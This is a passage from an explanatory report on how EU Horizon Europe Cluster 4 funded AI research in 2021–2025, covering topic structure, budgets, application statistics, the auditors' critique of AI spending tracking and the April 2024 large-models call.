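# AI calls in Horizon Europe Cluster 4, 2021–2025: structure, budgets and trustworthiness requirements

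## How does Cluster 4 turn EU research money into AI calls?

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027, with a budget of €95.5 billion. It funds most of its collaborative research through six "clusters", each covering a broad field such as health or climate. Cluster 4, "Digital, Industry and Space", includes most of the programme's collaborative research on artificial intelligence. For each cluster, the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes descriptions of the research it wants, each with a budget and a deadline. Groups of universities, companies and research institutes then compete to carry out the research.

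Those descriptions appear in a work programme, which the Commission adopts as a legal decision for one or two years at a time. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2021-2022* (2021), in its version of 23 August 2021, covers Cluster 4 in 512 pages and budgets about €3.5 billion. It has three layers. A *destination* is a group of topics that serve one expected impact. Within a destination, the Commission opens *calls*, which are invitations to submit proposals by a given date. Each call is made up of *topics*. Applicants apply to a topic, which covers one research need and has its own code, budget and conditions.

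### The six destinations

The Commission based each of the six destinations on one expected impact in its Strategic Plan for Horizon Europe. Four of them include AI topics, though none is specifically about AI. The budgets below combine each destination's 2021 and 2022 calls, as given in the August 2021 version.

| Destination | Short name in topic codes | Call budgets (€ million) | Where AI comes in |
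|---|---|---|---|
| Climate neutral, circular and digitised production | TWIN-TRANSITION | 737.5 | Two topics on AI and robotics in manufacturing |
| Increased autonomy in key strategic value chains for resilient industry | RESILIENCE | 766.4 | No topic with AI in its title |
| World leading data and computing technologies | DATA | 346.0 | Topics on data technologies and an AI-enabled cloud |
| Digital and emerging technologies for competitiveness and fit for the Green Deal | DIGITAL-EMERGING | 606.4 | A heading on AI, data and robotics, and another on robots |
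| Open strategic autonomy in space-based infrastructures, services, applications and data | SPACE | 221.9 | No topic with AI in its title |
| A human-centred and ethical development of digital and industrial technologies | HUMAN | 327.0 | A heading called "Leadership in AI based on trust" |

HUMAN and DIGITAL-EMERGING are the most important destinations for AI. Roughly, the Commission put research on making AI trustworthy (lawful, ethical and robust, in the EU's usage) into HUMAN, and industrial applications and robotics into DIGITAL-EMERGING. The size of a destination is a poor guide to its AI content, because HUMAN also funds internet technology, extended reality and advice on intellectual property.

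### Who writes the work programme

Commission departments draft the text. A Programme Committee of delegates from the member states then discusses it and votes, under a procedure called comitology. The Commission controls the drafting throughout, but it cannot adopt a draft as it stands if a qualified majority of governments votes against it. Drafts, whose figures are not binding, circulate for months before adoption, and some leak. Science Business' *AI tops €550M digital R&D agenda in Horizon Europe, leaked document shows* describes one from May 2024, in which the Commission was considering €45 million for research to help organisations comply with EU digital law, including an AI "auto-compliance" system, in projects of €7 million to €9 million each.

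Industry and research institutes can also influence the AI calls through the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership. The Commission's partner is ADRA, an association that had more than 130 members by early 2024. ADRA writes a research agenda for the field, and the Commission draws on it when preparing some of the AI topics, a practice called co-programming. These topics carry the partnership's name in their titles. A European Commission (2025) brochure described newly funded projects as tackling challenges "as prioritised in the strategy developed by ADRA".

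It is less clear how much this influence amounts to. The European Court of Auditors (2024), the EU's external auditor, found in its special report on the EU's AI ambition that co-programmed grants made up only 15% of all Horizon Europe AI grants at the end of 2022, because the partnership helps to shape calls only in Cluster 4. The plan for 2021–2027 is €1.3 billion from Horizon Europe and €1.3 billion from private investors. The private sum is about a third of the combined target set by two earlier partnerships, on robotics and on big data, and the auditors thought this contradicted the Commission's aim of drawing more private money into AI. In its published replies, the European Commission (2024) said it expected the new partnership to bring in private money at a similar ratio to the earlier ones. That is hard to check because the earlier partnerships' results rest on an anonymised survey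 whose reliability the auditors could not establish.

The Commission can amend a work programme after adopting it. It published the 2021–2022 programme in June 2021 and had adopted a new version by 23 August. In that version, it said that 21 actions on quantum and space technology would open only in October, and that before then it intended to make another change, widening the list of countries whose organisations could take part, after discussion in the Programme Committee. AI topics have changed too. The Commission told the auditors that it updated "all the existing planned calls for proposals" after the arrival of generative AI. An amendment can change a topic's budget as well as its wording, so interpreting a budget figure requires knowing which version of the work programme it comes from.

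### One topic, taken apart

The first AI topic in the HUMAN destination shows how the pieces fit. Its title is "Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI: Scientific excellence boosting industrial competitiveness", and its code is HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-01. Reading from the left:

- HORIZON is the programme, Horizon Europe.
- CL4 is Cluster 4.
- 2021 is the year of the call.
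- HUMAN is the destination.
- The first 01 is the number of the call within that destination and year.
- The last 01 is the number of the topic within the call.

Topic numbers are only labels. This call has 24 topics, but the numbering has gaps and runs up to 31.

The abbreviation RIA after the title stands for research and innovation action. The other common types are the innovation action (IA), which is closer to the market, and the coordination and support action (CSA), which pays for networking, standards work and studies. The type determines what share of eligible costs the EU covers. The rate is 100% for an RIA. In some innovation actions under partnerships, the Commission was testing a 60% rate for everyone except non-profit bodies, to get industry to contribute more.

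The Commission also sets how mature the technology should be, using technology readiness levels (TRL) that run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). Projects under this topic should start at TRL 2–3 (a formulated concept or an experimental proof of it) and finish at TRL 4–5 (validation in a laboratory or a realistic setting). So the Commission was paying for research prototypes and did not require a finished product.

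The total budget is €36 million. The Commission estimated that each project would need around €4 million, so it expected to fund nine. The topic covers five research areas. The Commission reserved at least three places for new approaches to the "intelligence" and autonomy of AI systems, and at least one for each of the other four areas, as long as the proposals passed the quality thresholds. The remaining two places would go by overall ranking. A proposal could therefore lose to a lower-scoring one from an area with less competition.

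Below these conditions, the topic text has two parts, "Expected Outcome" and "Scope", which are easy to confuse. Expected Outcome describes the change that a project's results should help to bring about. This topic lists five outcomes, and applicants must contribute to at least one. One outcome is simply "Greener AI". No €4 million project will deliver that alone, so the Commission asks only for a contribution.

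Scope describes the work itself, and at much greater length. Here the Commission sets out the five research areas and tells applicants to choose one:

1. new learning methods, including hybrids of learning and symbolic reasoning
2. transparency and explainability
3. AI that needs less data and energy
4. AI on small devices near the sensors
5. "socially aware" AI that can cope with large mixed communities of people and machines

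It also expects every project to measure its progress, share results through the public AI-on-demand platform, and set aside tasks for cooperation with the partnership. The expected impact applies to the whole destination, a level above both parts, and a proposal has to set out a "credible pathway" towards it.

Nearly every number in the topic is *indicative*, a term the Commission explains partly in footnotes. The €36 million is available only if the EU's annual budget provides it. The €4 million is an estimate, and applicants may ask for more or less. The nine projects follow from the other two numbers, so a few expensive winners would mean fewer grants. The official in charge could also open the call up to a month early or late and delay the deadline of 21 October 2021 by up to two months. The EU's actual spending on a topic is known only when the winners sign their grant agreements.

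### Why Cluster 4 has no AI budget

Cluster 4 has no AI budget, only individual AI topics whose budgets can be added up. In the budget table at the end of the 2021–2022 programme, every call draws on EU budget line 01.020240, and some also draw on NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Line 01.020240 pays for low-carbon steel and satellite parts as well as machine learning. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study of EU AI funding for the think tank Open Future, describes AI in Horizon Europe as a cross-cutting priority without its own budget line. It contrasts this with the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for putting digital technology to use, which has a dedicated AI objective.

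Any total therefore depends on which topics one counts. The HUMAN call of 2021 is worth €206 million. The topics under its AI heading come to €81 million, and those that also carry the partnership's label come to €49 million. Someone who wanted a larger or smaller total could defend any of these three figures.

The totals below for each work programme count only topics under a heading that names AI, such as "Leadership in AI based on trust" in HUMAN or "Innovation in AI, Data and Robotics" in DIGITAL-EMERGING. This report lists other topics that involve AI separately, for instance those on manufacturing, data technologies or robots. This rule excludes some real AI research and includes some work that is mostly about data or robotics, but anyone can check it against a table of contents.

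### The €1 billion pledge and the auditors

The lack of a budget line matters because the Commission promised a particular amount. In its Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence of December 2018, it planned to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe together from 2021 to 2027, which comes to at least €2 billion for 2021 and 2022.

Because the budget had no line for AI, the auditors had to reconstruct the spending by searching project titles in the Commission's grant records for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning". For 2021–2022 they found €1.4 billion in signed grants, €0.6 billion short of the target. Horizon Europe provided €1.0 billion of this, and Digital Europe and Horizon 2020, the previous research programme, provided €0.2 billion each. The auditors attributed the shortfall mainly to delay, since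 the EU adopted Horizon Europe only in April 2021 and the first work programme followed in June, which left time to sign very few AI grants that year.

The Commission's figure for the same two years is more than €3 billion, over twice as much. Part of the difference is timing, because the auditors counted signed grants while the Commission counted money it had "mobilised in the calls for proposals", some of which would reach projects later. The rest presumably comes from what each counted as AI. A title search misses a robotics project whose title never mentions AI. The Commission used a tagging system that flags the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe, and a broad tag can include projects where AI is a minor tool. The title search probably undercounts, but an outsider with the grant records can repeat it. Both figures include other parts of Horizon Europe and other programmes, so neither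 measures Cluster 4 alone.

The European Court of Auditors complained that the Commission lacked an "accurate overview" of the AI projects it was funding, as quoted in Science Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). Several Commission departments, executive agencies and joint undertakings managed the money, and no single body coordinated the projects. The EU paid for three separate, uncoordinated classifications of AI. The Commission did not tag AI projects systematically before 2021, and afterwards did so only in Horizon Europe. It also set no performance targets for its AI grants. The court's press release for the audit added that the investment targets were out of date, since the Commission had not changed them since 2018.

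The auditors recommended tagging AI spending by the same criteria across the whole EU budget, and setting measurable targets and indicators for AI. The Commission accepted neither recommendation. It objected to tagging partly on legal grounds, because the agreement that accompanies the EU's long-term budget lists climate, biodiversity and gender equality as the priorities to track, and the programme rules do not oblige anyone to supply data for a fourth. It also argued that more tracking would burden grant holders and national authorities, and that AI-specific indicators might not suit such a fast-moving technology. The objection about burden has some force for funds that national governments run, but much less for Cluster 4, where the Commission already tags the projects.

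In November 2024 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, agreed with the auditors that AI research needs measurable targets and indicators, but wanted them to add no new burdens. In June 2026 Warso and Keseru still found no consistent EU-wide method for tagging AI spending.

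## Which AI topics did the 2021–2022 programme fund, and with how much?

In the August 2021 version of the work programme, the HUMAN destination had €206 million for calls in 2021 and €121 million for calls in 2022. The European Commission planned five AI topics for 2021 with a combined budget of €81 million, or 39% of that year's call.

| 2021 topic | Type | Budget (€ million) | Grants expected |
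|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency | RIA | 36 | 9 |
| Coordination, awareness, standardisation and adoption | CSA | 13 | 2 |
| Network of excellence centres on safe and secure AI | RIA | 9 | 1 |
| Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI | RIA | 10 | 3 |
| AI to fight disinformation | RIA | 13 | 2 |

Unlike the robustness topic, which paid for research prototypes, the coordination topic involved no research. Its title included "standardisation", but more than two-thirds of its budget, about €9 million, was meant for a project to maintain the AI-on-demand platform, where researchers share code, tools and data. A second project, of about €4 million, would support the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership and the writing of technical standards. Its tasks included running an online observatory of AI standards worldwide, finding gaps in those standards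 and helping Europeans take part in international standards bodies.

The Commission wanted the excellence network to be a single consortium that would bring leading AI laboratories together with safety engineers and cybersecurity specialists to work on AI systems that are safe and secure by design. This work included standard ways to measure robustness, techniques for protecting privacy, and explanations clear enough for people to detect a threat and recover from it. The network could pass up to a fifth of its grant to other laboratories, with a limit of €60,000 each. The Commission described it as a pillar of the "European AI lighthouse", its name for a family of such networks that it had started under Horizon 2020. Of the five topics, this one has the smallest budget and is the only one with safety as its main subject, although the robustness topic partly overlaps with it.

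The bias topic covered recommender systems, algorithmic decision-making and surveillance software, including facial recognition. Projects had to develop ways of measuring and reducing bias, and train AI researchers and practitioners to avoid it. Applicants to the disinformation topic could build tools either for journalists and researchers to detect deepfakes and trace how they spread, or for citizens to check what they see online. The Commission expected projects in both topics to produce somewhat more mature technology than those in the robustness topic, reaching TRL 5–6 by the end instead of TRL 4–5.

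### The 2022 topics, and a change of timetable

The Commission planned two AI topics in HUMAN for 2022. The smaller, "AI for human empowerment", had €16 million for about four projects on people and AI systems working as partners. Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers to applicants, reproduces the Commission's text in *AI for human empowerment (AI, Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*. Applicants could work on systems that share control of a task with a person or that support human decisions. As a pilot, every project also had to devote some effort to new ways for citizens to engage with AI development.

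The larger topic provided €34.5 million for a second round of excellence networks, with three grants of about €11.5 million each. The call text in Ideal-ist's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres* lists two subjects. The first is "Next Generation AI", foundational research to make systems more accurate, robust, verifiable and adaptable. The second is any priority in the partnership's research agenda that earlier networks had not covered. This round had nearly four times the budget of the 2021 network on safe and secure AI, but it addressed safety mainly through technical properties such as robustness. The Commission may have thought the earlier network already covered safety, since it told applicants to complement existing networks.

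In August 2021 both topics belonged to the call 2022-HUMAN-01, with a deadline of 5 April 2022. Business Finland's *Cluster 4* (2022), a guide that the Finnish innovation agency updated on 14 January, lists them under a new call, 2022-HUMAN-02, with a deadline of 16 November. Both topics also received new codes. "AI for human empowerment", for example, went from HORIZON-CL4-2022-HUMAN-01-01 to HORIZON-CL4-2022-HUMAN-02-01. The old call kept €70.5 million and the new one had €50.5 million. These add up to the original €121 million, so the Commission changed the timetable but not the destination's total.

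It also moved three DIGITAL-EMERGING topics on AI and robotics, worth €83.5 million, from an April deadline to the same November one. Business Finland gives no reason for either move.

The delay matters for the dispute over the EU's AI spending because it pushed grant signing from 2022 into 2023. The Commission has up to five months after a deadline to inform applicants of the outcome, and three more to sign grants. It would have had to sign by early December 2022 under the April deadline, but expected to sign the first HUMAN grants by June 2023 under the November one. The five delayed topics were worth €134 million, a little over a fifth of the €0.6 billion by which signed AI grants for 2021–2022 fell short of the EU's target. The auditors' search of project titles would probably have missed some of that money anyway, so a fifth is an upper estimate of the delay's contribution to the shortfall.

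### Industry and robots

DIGITAL-EMERGING had seven topics on AI and robotics, worth €188.5 million in total. The 2021 budgets below come from the August 2021 version of the work programme, and the 2022 budgets from Business Finland's guide of January 2022.

| Year | Topic | Heading | Type | Budget (€ million) | Grants expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI, data and robotics for the Green Deal | AI | IA | 27 | 7 |
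| 2021 | AI, data and robotics at work | AI | IA | 22 | 6 |
| 2021 | Pushing the limit of robotics cognition | Robots | RIA | 44.5 | 9 |
| 2021 | Network of excellence centres in robotics | Robots | RIA | 11.5 | 1 |
| 2022 | AI, data and robotics for industry optimisation | AI | IA | 19 | 5 |
| 2022 | Pushing the limit of physical intelligence and performance | Robots | RIA | 28.5 | 7 |
| 2022 | Increased robotics capabilities in key sectors | Robots | IA | 36 | 6 |

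The three topics under the AI heading were all innovation actions, whereas HUMAN's AI heading contained only research and coordination actions. The Green Deal topic covered uses such as saving energy, sorting waste and sending robots into harsh environments. At least half of its winning projects had to include a major robotics demonstrator. The topic on work covered robots that keep people away from dangerous jobs and AI that supports professionals' decisions.

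Both 2021 innovation actions funded projects of two sizes. In projects of around €3 million, technology suppliers would work directly with the industry that needed their product. In projects of around €5 million, a group of companies would describe problems they shared and hold competitions for firms to solve them. The larger projects had to set aside at least 40% of their grant for small companies and start-ups, with a limit of €200,000 each, so a €5 million project would support at least ten firms. These firms did not have to apply to the Commission.

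Robotics received more money than AI in this destination, €120.5 million against €68 million. The largest robotics topic, on cognition, had a budget of €44.5 million, more than any topic under HUMAN's AI heading. It funded work on robots that understand their surroundings better and need less supervision, or that work more smoothly with people. Each project had to demonstrate its progress in at least three real-world scenarios.

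### AI in the data and manufacturing topics

Three topics in the DATA destination carry the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership's name, although the destination has no AI heading. They cover privacy and responsible data handling (€52 million, 2021), data management (€30 million, 2021) and data trading (€52 million, 2022). Much of this is groundwork for AI. For example, applicants to the data management topic were to build tools that label data, generate synthetic data and identify bias.

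A fourth DATA topic, "Cognitive Cloud", has AI in its full title but is not part of the partnership. Its 2022 budget was €50 million, for about ten projects using AI to decide whether computing should happen in a central data centre or close to the user. Other topics in the destination, on analysing very large or messy datasets and on programming swarms of devices, also involve AI to varying degrees.

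In manufacturing, the Commission planned two innovation actions for 2021, which the AI partnership shared with Made in Europe, the manufacturing partnership. One had €28 million for robots that work with people on flexible production lines. The other had €18 million for AI that makes production more sustainable and easier to adapt. Projects in the second action had to provide tools that factory staff could use without advanced skills, and show an economic return in at least two realistic cases.

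NextGenerationEU partly funded these industrial topics, providing €42.4 million of the €50 million for Cognitive Cloud, €26.1 million of the €46 million for the two manufacturing topics, and €16.1 million of the €27 million for the Green Deal topic. It did not fund the AI topics in HUMAN.

The pilot with a 60% funding rate hardly affected AI. The Commission introduced it for some partnership topics that start above TRL 4 and reach TRL 7 or 8. A 2021 topic on zero-defect manufacturing applies the lower rate to companies, whether or not they belong to the partnership. The topic on robots for flexible production has the same TRL range, 5 to 7, and the same expected grant size, but the normal funding rate. The normal rate also applies to all other 2021 innovation actions that carry the AI partnership's name.

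### Adding up the topics

The programme budgeted €199.5 million for AI over the two years, counting only topics under a heading that names AI. That is just under 7% of the roughly €3 billion in Cluster 4's calls.

| Group of topics (€ million) | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI heading in HUMAN | 81 | 50.5 | 131.5 |
| AI heading in DIGITAL-EMERGING | 49 | 19 | 68 |
| **Headings that name AI** | **130** | **69.5** | **199.5** |
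| Robots heading in DIGITAL-EMERGING | 56 | 64.5 | 120.5 |
| Data topics under the AI partnership | 82 | 52 | 134 |
| Cognitive Cloud | – | 50 | 50 |
| AI in manufacturing | 46 | – | 46 |
| **All of the above** | **314** | **236** | **550** |

The narrow total fell by almost half from 2021 to 2022, while the money for robots rose slightly. The broad total of €550 million is a little over half of the €1.0 billion in Horizon Europe AI grants that the European Court of Auditors found for the same period. This is despite the broad total including topics whose grants came too late for the auditors' count. Much of Horizon Europe's AI money must therefore have come from other Cluster 4 topics or other parts of the programme.

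The topics with the AI partnership's name in their titles, across all four destinations, come to €393.5 million. That is 30% of the €1.3 billion that the EU planned to provide through the partnership by 2027. After two of the seven years, planned public funding was therefore roughly on schedule, although €46 million of the total was for manufacturing topics that the partnership shared.

### Competition for the money

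Applicants submitted 206 proposals to the 2021 HUMAN call as a whole, and 137 passed the quality thresholds, according to the Commission's results reproduced in Ideal-ist's *AI to fight disinformation (RIA)*. Funding requests in those 137 totalled €673.3 million, over three times the €206 million available. The second HUMAN call of 2022, which contained only the two AI topics, received 128 proposals, of which 74 passed the thresholds, according to Ideal-ist. Requests totalled €557.9 million, about eleven times the €50.5 million available.

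The number of proposals for each topic shows where the pressure was.

| Topic | Proposals | Grants expected | Proposals per expected grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and transparency (2021) | 38 | 9 | 4 |
| Coordination and standards (2021) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Safe and secure AI network (2021) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bias (2021) | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| Disinformation (2021) | 22 | 2 | 11 |
| AI for human empowerment (2022) | 115 | 4 | 29 |
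| Second round of networks (2022) | 13 | 3 | 4 |

Only two groups applied to create the safe and secure AI network, which left the Commission with very little choice for its main investment in AI safety. A network of this kind is supposed to unite many of Europe's best laboratories, leaving few partners for a rival bid, so the low number of applications does not necessarily mean that researchers lacked interest in safety.

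Competition for medium-sized AI grants under HUMAN increased between 2021 and 2022, mostly because fewer grants were available. In 2021, the robustness, bias and disinformation topics together had €59 million for 14 projects and attracted 84 proposals. In 2022, the only such topic was "AI for human empowerment", which had €16 million for four projects and attracted 115 proposals. The number of proposals rose by 37%, while the number of expected grants fell by 71%.

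Applicants in 2022 also seem to have asked for much more than the Commission had estimated. If all 13 network proposals passed the thresholds and asked for the expected €11.5 million each, the other 61 passing proposals asked for an average of €6.7 million, against an estimate of around €4 million. At that average, €16 million would pay for two projects instead of four. The budget was indicative, so the Commission could still have added money to fund more. With the planned seven grants, it would have turned down 67 of the 74 proposals that its evaluators had judged good enough to fund.

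## How did the AI topics and budgets change from 2023 to 2025?

The Commission adopted the second work programme on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its plans for 2023 and 2024 predate the boom in generative AI. They mostly continue the themes of 2021–2022. HUMAN had €256.5 million for 2023 but only €61 million for 2024, according to a version of the *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2024* that predates an amendment of April 2024. The total of €317.5 million is close to the €327 million HUMAN had in the first programme.

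The Commission split the 2023 budget between two calls, both with a deadline of 29 March 2023. The larger call, 2023-HUMAN-01-CNECT, had €201.5 million and included all five AI topics. CNECT is short for DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. Two more AI topics were planned for 2024.

| Year | Topic | Type | Budget (€ million) | Per project (€ million) | Grants expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
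| 2023 | Efficient trustworthy AI | RIA | 35 | 7–9 | 5 |
| 2023 | Large-scale pilots on trustworthy AI, data and robotics | IA | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 2023 | Natural language understanding and interaction | RIA | 20 | 6–8 | 3 |
| 2023 | Grand challenges in AI | CSA | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2023 | Through AI from disinformation to trust | IA | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 2024 | Explainable and robust AI | RIA | 30 | 9–10 | 3 |
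| 2024 | Collaborative intelligence | RIA | 20 | 5 | 4 |

The AI topics have a budget of €93 million for 2023 and €50 million for 2024. The total of €143 million is slightly more than the €131.5 million for 2021–2022. The HUMAN destination's overall budget fell in 2024, but more than three-quarters of the cut was to subjects other than AI, so AI's share of the budget rose from 36% to 82%.

"Efficient trustworthy AI" developed one research area from the 2021 robustness topic, AI that needs less data and energy. Applicants could focus either on preparing training data, for instance by automating its cleaning and labelling or generating it synthetically, or on lighter models that learn from fewer examples. The language topic was the closest in the original plan to today's generative AI. It funded large pre-trained models covering many European languages, for uses such as translation and conversational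 assistants.

The pilots and the disinformation topic were for more mature technology, reaching TRL 6–7. The disinformation projects were to take the results of the 2021 topic closer to the market, either for media professionals or for ordinary users.

The "grand challenges" topic was a new kind of action for HUMAN. A single consortium would run at least three open competitions on problems such as robustness, explainability and language understanding, and award at least half of its €4 million grant in prizes of up to €500,000. Teams that already had grants from the related research topics were expected to compete but could not win money. This let the Commission compare the projects it funded with other teams on the same benchmark, which ordinary grants do not allow.

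Two funding rules that had barely affected AI in the first programme now mattered more. NextGenerationEU had paid for none of HUMAN's AI topics in 2021–2022 but provided €32.85 million of the €93 million for 2023. The reduced funding rate of 60% applied to the large-scale pilots, so companies in those projects had to find at least 40% of their costs elsewhere.

### Robotics and data

In DIGITAL-EMERGING, the Commission merged AI and robotics under one heading, whereas the first programme had kept them separate. The heading had four topics worth €150 million in the same version. The figures for the DATA destination come from the text adopted in December 2022, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2024* (2022). All seven topics below carry the name of the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership.

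| Year | Destination | Topic | Type | Budget (€ million) | Grants expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | DIGITAL-EMERGING | AI-driven autonomous robots | RIA | 30 | 4 |
| 2023 | DIGITAL-EMERGING | Advanced human–robot interaction | IA | 30 | 3 |
| 2024 | DIGITAL-EMERGING | AI-powered robots: step change in functionality | RIA | 30 | 4 |
| 2024 | DIGITAL-EMERGING | Industrial leadership: competitiveness and the green transition | IA | 60 | 5 |
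| 2023 | DATA | Data life cycle, architectures and standards | RIA | 45 | 5 |
| 2023 | DATA | Cognitive computing continuum | RIA | 28 | 6 |
| 2024 | DATA | AI-driven data operations and compliance | IA | 38 | 4 |

The two research topics on robots called for a clear advance on the state of the art in non-repetitive tasks. The Commission's examples for 2024 included robots that navigate a crowded transport hub and robots that assemble soft materials such as textiles.

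The topic on human–robot interaction offered a choice similar to the one in the 2021 innovation actions. A project could support many small firms, passing on at least half of its grant in amounts of up to €200,000, or run large pilots with major companies. Each project was worth around €10 million, compared with €3 million or €5 million in the 2021 actions.

The call budget for the DATA destination shrank most, from €346 million in the first programme to €161 million. The destination's compliance topic, for automated tools that help organisations follow data and AI law, also used the 60% rate. One further topic involves AI but does not belong to the partnership. It provides €45 million for two large pilots of smart devices that process data close to where they collect it.

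The Commission set aside €46 million for AI and robotics in the manufacturing destination in 2021, but no topic in that destination had AI in its title in 2023–2024.

The combined budget for AI and robotics topics was lower in 2023–2024 than in the previous period. The budget under the AI headings rose from €199.5 million to €293 million, but the later figure includes robotics topics that had their own heading before the merger.

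| Group of topics (€ million) | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024, before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| AI heading in HUMAN | 131.5 | 143 |
| AI and robots in DIGITAL-EMERGING | 188.5 | 150 |
| Data and cloud | 184 | 111 |
| AI in manufacturing | 46 | – |
| **Total** | **550** | **404** |

The Commission planned about a quarter less for AI in the broad sense, while spending on AI in HUMAN grew slightly. But topics that name the partnership total €394 million, almost exactly what they received in 2021–2022. This brings their four-year total to €787.5 million, or 61% of the €1.3 billion planned for seven years.

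### A bar on organisations in China

In 2023–2024 the Commission excluded organisations established in China from participating in innovation actions "in any capacity". The rule appears in the introductions to the HUMAN, DIGITAL-EMERGING and DATA calls.

It covers only innovation actions, the projects closest to the market. Four of the topics under the AI headings are innovation actions, and they account for €124 million of the €293 million. It does not cover the other topics, which include all the basic research on robust, explainable or efficient AI. This is more consistent with concern about losing commercial technology than with concern about sharing science, although the two are hard to separate in AI, where a research result can become a product within months.

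The bar depends on where an organisation is established. In a 2023 quantum-sensing topic, the Commission also excluded organisations established in eligible countries but controlled by an ineligible country, unless their host government gave guarantees. It introduced an ownership check for AI in 2024, in the call described next.

### The amendment of April 2024

On 17 April 2024 the Commission announced a change to the 2023–2024 programme that added almost €1.4 billion across Horizon Europe, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission mobilises additional €1.4 billion to support Horizon Europe*. Of this, €648 million went to the EU Missions, a separate set of projects on goals such as restoring rivers. AI received a new call, HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03, which opened on 23 April with €72.5 million. Euresearch's *New Call for Proposals on AI* (2024) lists its four topics:

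- advancing large AI models (€50 million)
- explainable and robust AI (€15 million)
- digital humanism, a network linking computer scientists with the humanities and social sciences (€1.5 million)
- European participation in international ICT standards (€6 million)

The call seems to have replaced the original HUMAN call of 2024, since two of that call's three topics reappear in it under the same titles and only "Collaborative intelligence" is missing. If so, the amendment raised the planned AI money in HUMAN for 2024 only from €50 million to €65 million, but greatly changed what the money was for. "Explainable and robust AI" fell from €30 million to €15 million, and more than three-quarters of the AI budget was now for large models. The Commission presented this in the press as a single investment in AI, as ANSA's *European Commission to invest over 65 mn euros in AI* (2024) reported. EUbusiness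 put the whole package at over €112 million, including €40 million for quantum technology.

The large-models topic is the first in HUMAN mainly about general-purpose AI. The call text, reproduced in Ideal-ist's *Advancing Large AI Models*, names OpenAI's GPT-4V and Meta's Llama 2 as examples of the technology. Projects had to train a foundation model that handles several kinds of data and then adapt it to particular tasks. They could add unusual kinds of data, such as sensor or satellite readings, or try to exceed the state of the art with more familiar kinds. The purpose was to expand what the models can do, though safety was among the "topics of interest" and every project had to test its models.

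The Commission expected to make two grants of €25 million, each more than twice as large as any it had previously planned under HUMAN's AI heading. A project could spend up to 10% of its budget, about €2.5 million, on computing for code development and small experiments, so the grants mostly paid for people. The topic did not fund the main training runs. A project's success depended on getting time on public supercomputers for these, and its proposal had to explain how it would do so.

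Projects also had to publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, unless they had a legitimate reason not to. Every participant had to submit an ownership and control declaration. The form was missing from the submission system at first, and the Commission let applicants send it later.

### Who applied in 2024

The call closed on 18 September 2024 with 183 proposals. Ideal-ist also reproduces the Commission's results.

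| Topic | Budget (€ million) | Proposals | Passed the thresholds | Selected | Lowest funded score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI models | 50 | 27 | 19 | 2 | 14.5 |
| Explainable and robust AI | 15 | 131 | 92 | 3 | 15 |
| Digital humanism | 1.5 | 23 | 10 | 1 | 14.5 |
| ICT standards | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12.5 |

The topic on explainable and robust AI received almost five times as many proposals as the one on large models, though its budget was less than a third as large. Funding requests in the 92 proposals that passed totalled €673 million, or 45 times the budget, compared with about nine times for large models.

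A proposal needed full marks to win a grant for explainable and robust AI. Fourteen proposals scored 14 or more, and the Commission selected three. The evaluators can hardly have been separating good research from bad at that level, since a half-point deduction for a vague work plan would have been enough to lose.

These numbers are some of the best evidence on whether a lack of ideas or money limits European research on trustworthy AI, and they suggest that money is the limit. They need some discounting, because a topic that almost any machine-learning group can enter will always attract more bids than one that requires the skills to train a foundation model, and some groups may have relabelled ordinary research to fit the title. But 92 proposals passed the Commission's quality thresholds, and the original €30 million would have paid for roughly twice as many of them as were funded.

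Across the whole call, 7 of 183 proposals succeeded, just under 4%. In the first HUMAN call of 2021, which included many topics unrelated to AI, 46 of 193 succeeded, or 24% (Business Finland, 2026).

Part of the difference comes from the size of grants. In 2021 the Commission planned 17 grants under HUMAN's AI heading, averaging €4.8 million. In 2023 it planned 14, averaging €6.6 million. The two AI topics of the April 2024 call produced five grants, averaging €13 million if the Commission kept to the budget. Larger grants make sense for training large models, which small teams cannot do. The case for them is weaker in explainability research, much of which needs neither a big consortium nor much computing.

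### GenAI4EU and the 2025 calls

The programme for 2025 covers a single year. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2025* (2025) dates from 14 May 2025, and most deadlines followed quickly. UKRO (2025), the UK Research Office, told applicants to expect September or October deadlines for calls with a single round of evaluation. The Commission had published a draft of the Cluster 4 part before adoption, which gave applicants some warning.

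The Commission kept the destinations but stopped giving each its own calls. The topic code HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-01 puts the destination before the call number, while HORIZON-CL4-2025-03-HUMAN-18 puts the call number, 03, first. Call 03 also contains topics labelled DIGITAL-EMERGING, as does call 04. A call's budget therefore no longer matches a destination's budget, and finding the HUMAN total for 2025 requires adding up the budgets of its topics.

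The division between trustworthy AI in HUMAN and industrial AI in DIGITAL-EMERGING also became less clear. A year before adoption, the European Commission's *1st Draft Work Programme 2025* (2024) already grouped data ecosystems, AI in cloud computing and a hub for generative AI under a single heading, "AI-GenAI / Data / Robotics".

That hub belongs to GenAI4EU, the Commission's initiative to spread generative AI in European industry and public services. GenAI4EU is a label on topics in several parts of Horizon Europe and has no call of its own. The Commission lists two such topics in the health cluster, on biomedical research and on patient care, and one on cybersecurity in the civil security cluster. The 2025 AI topics in Cluster 4 included the following:

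| Topic | Code, after HORIZON-CL4- | Details |
|---|---|---|
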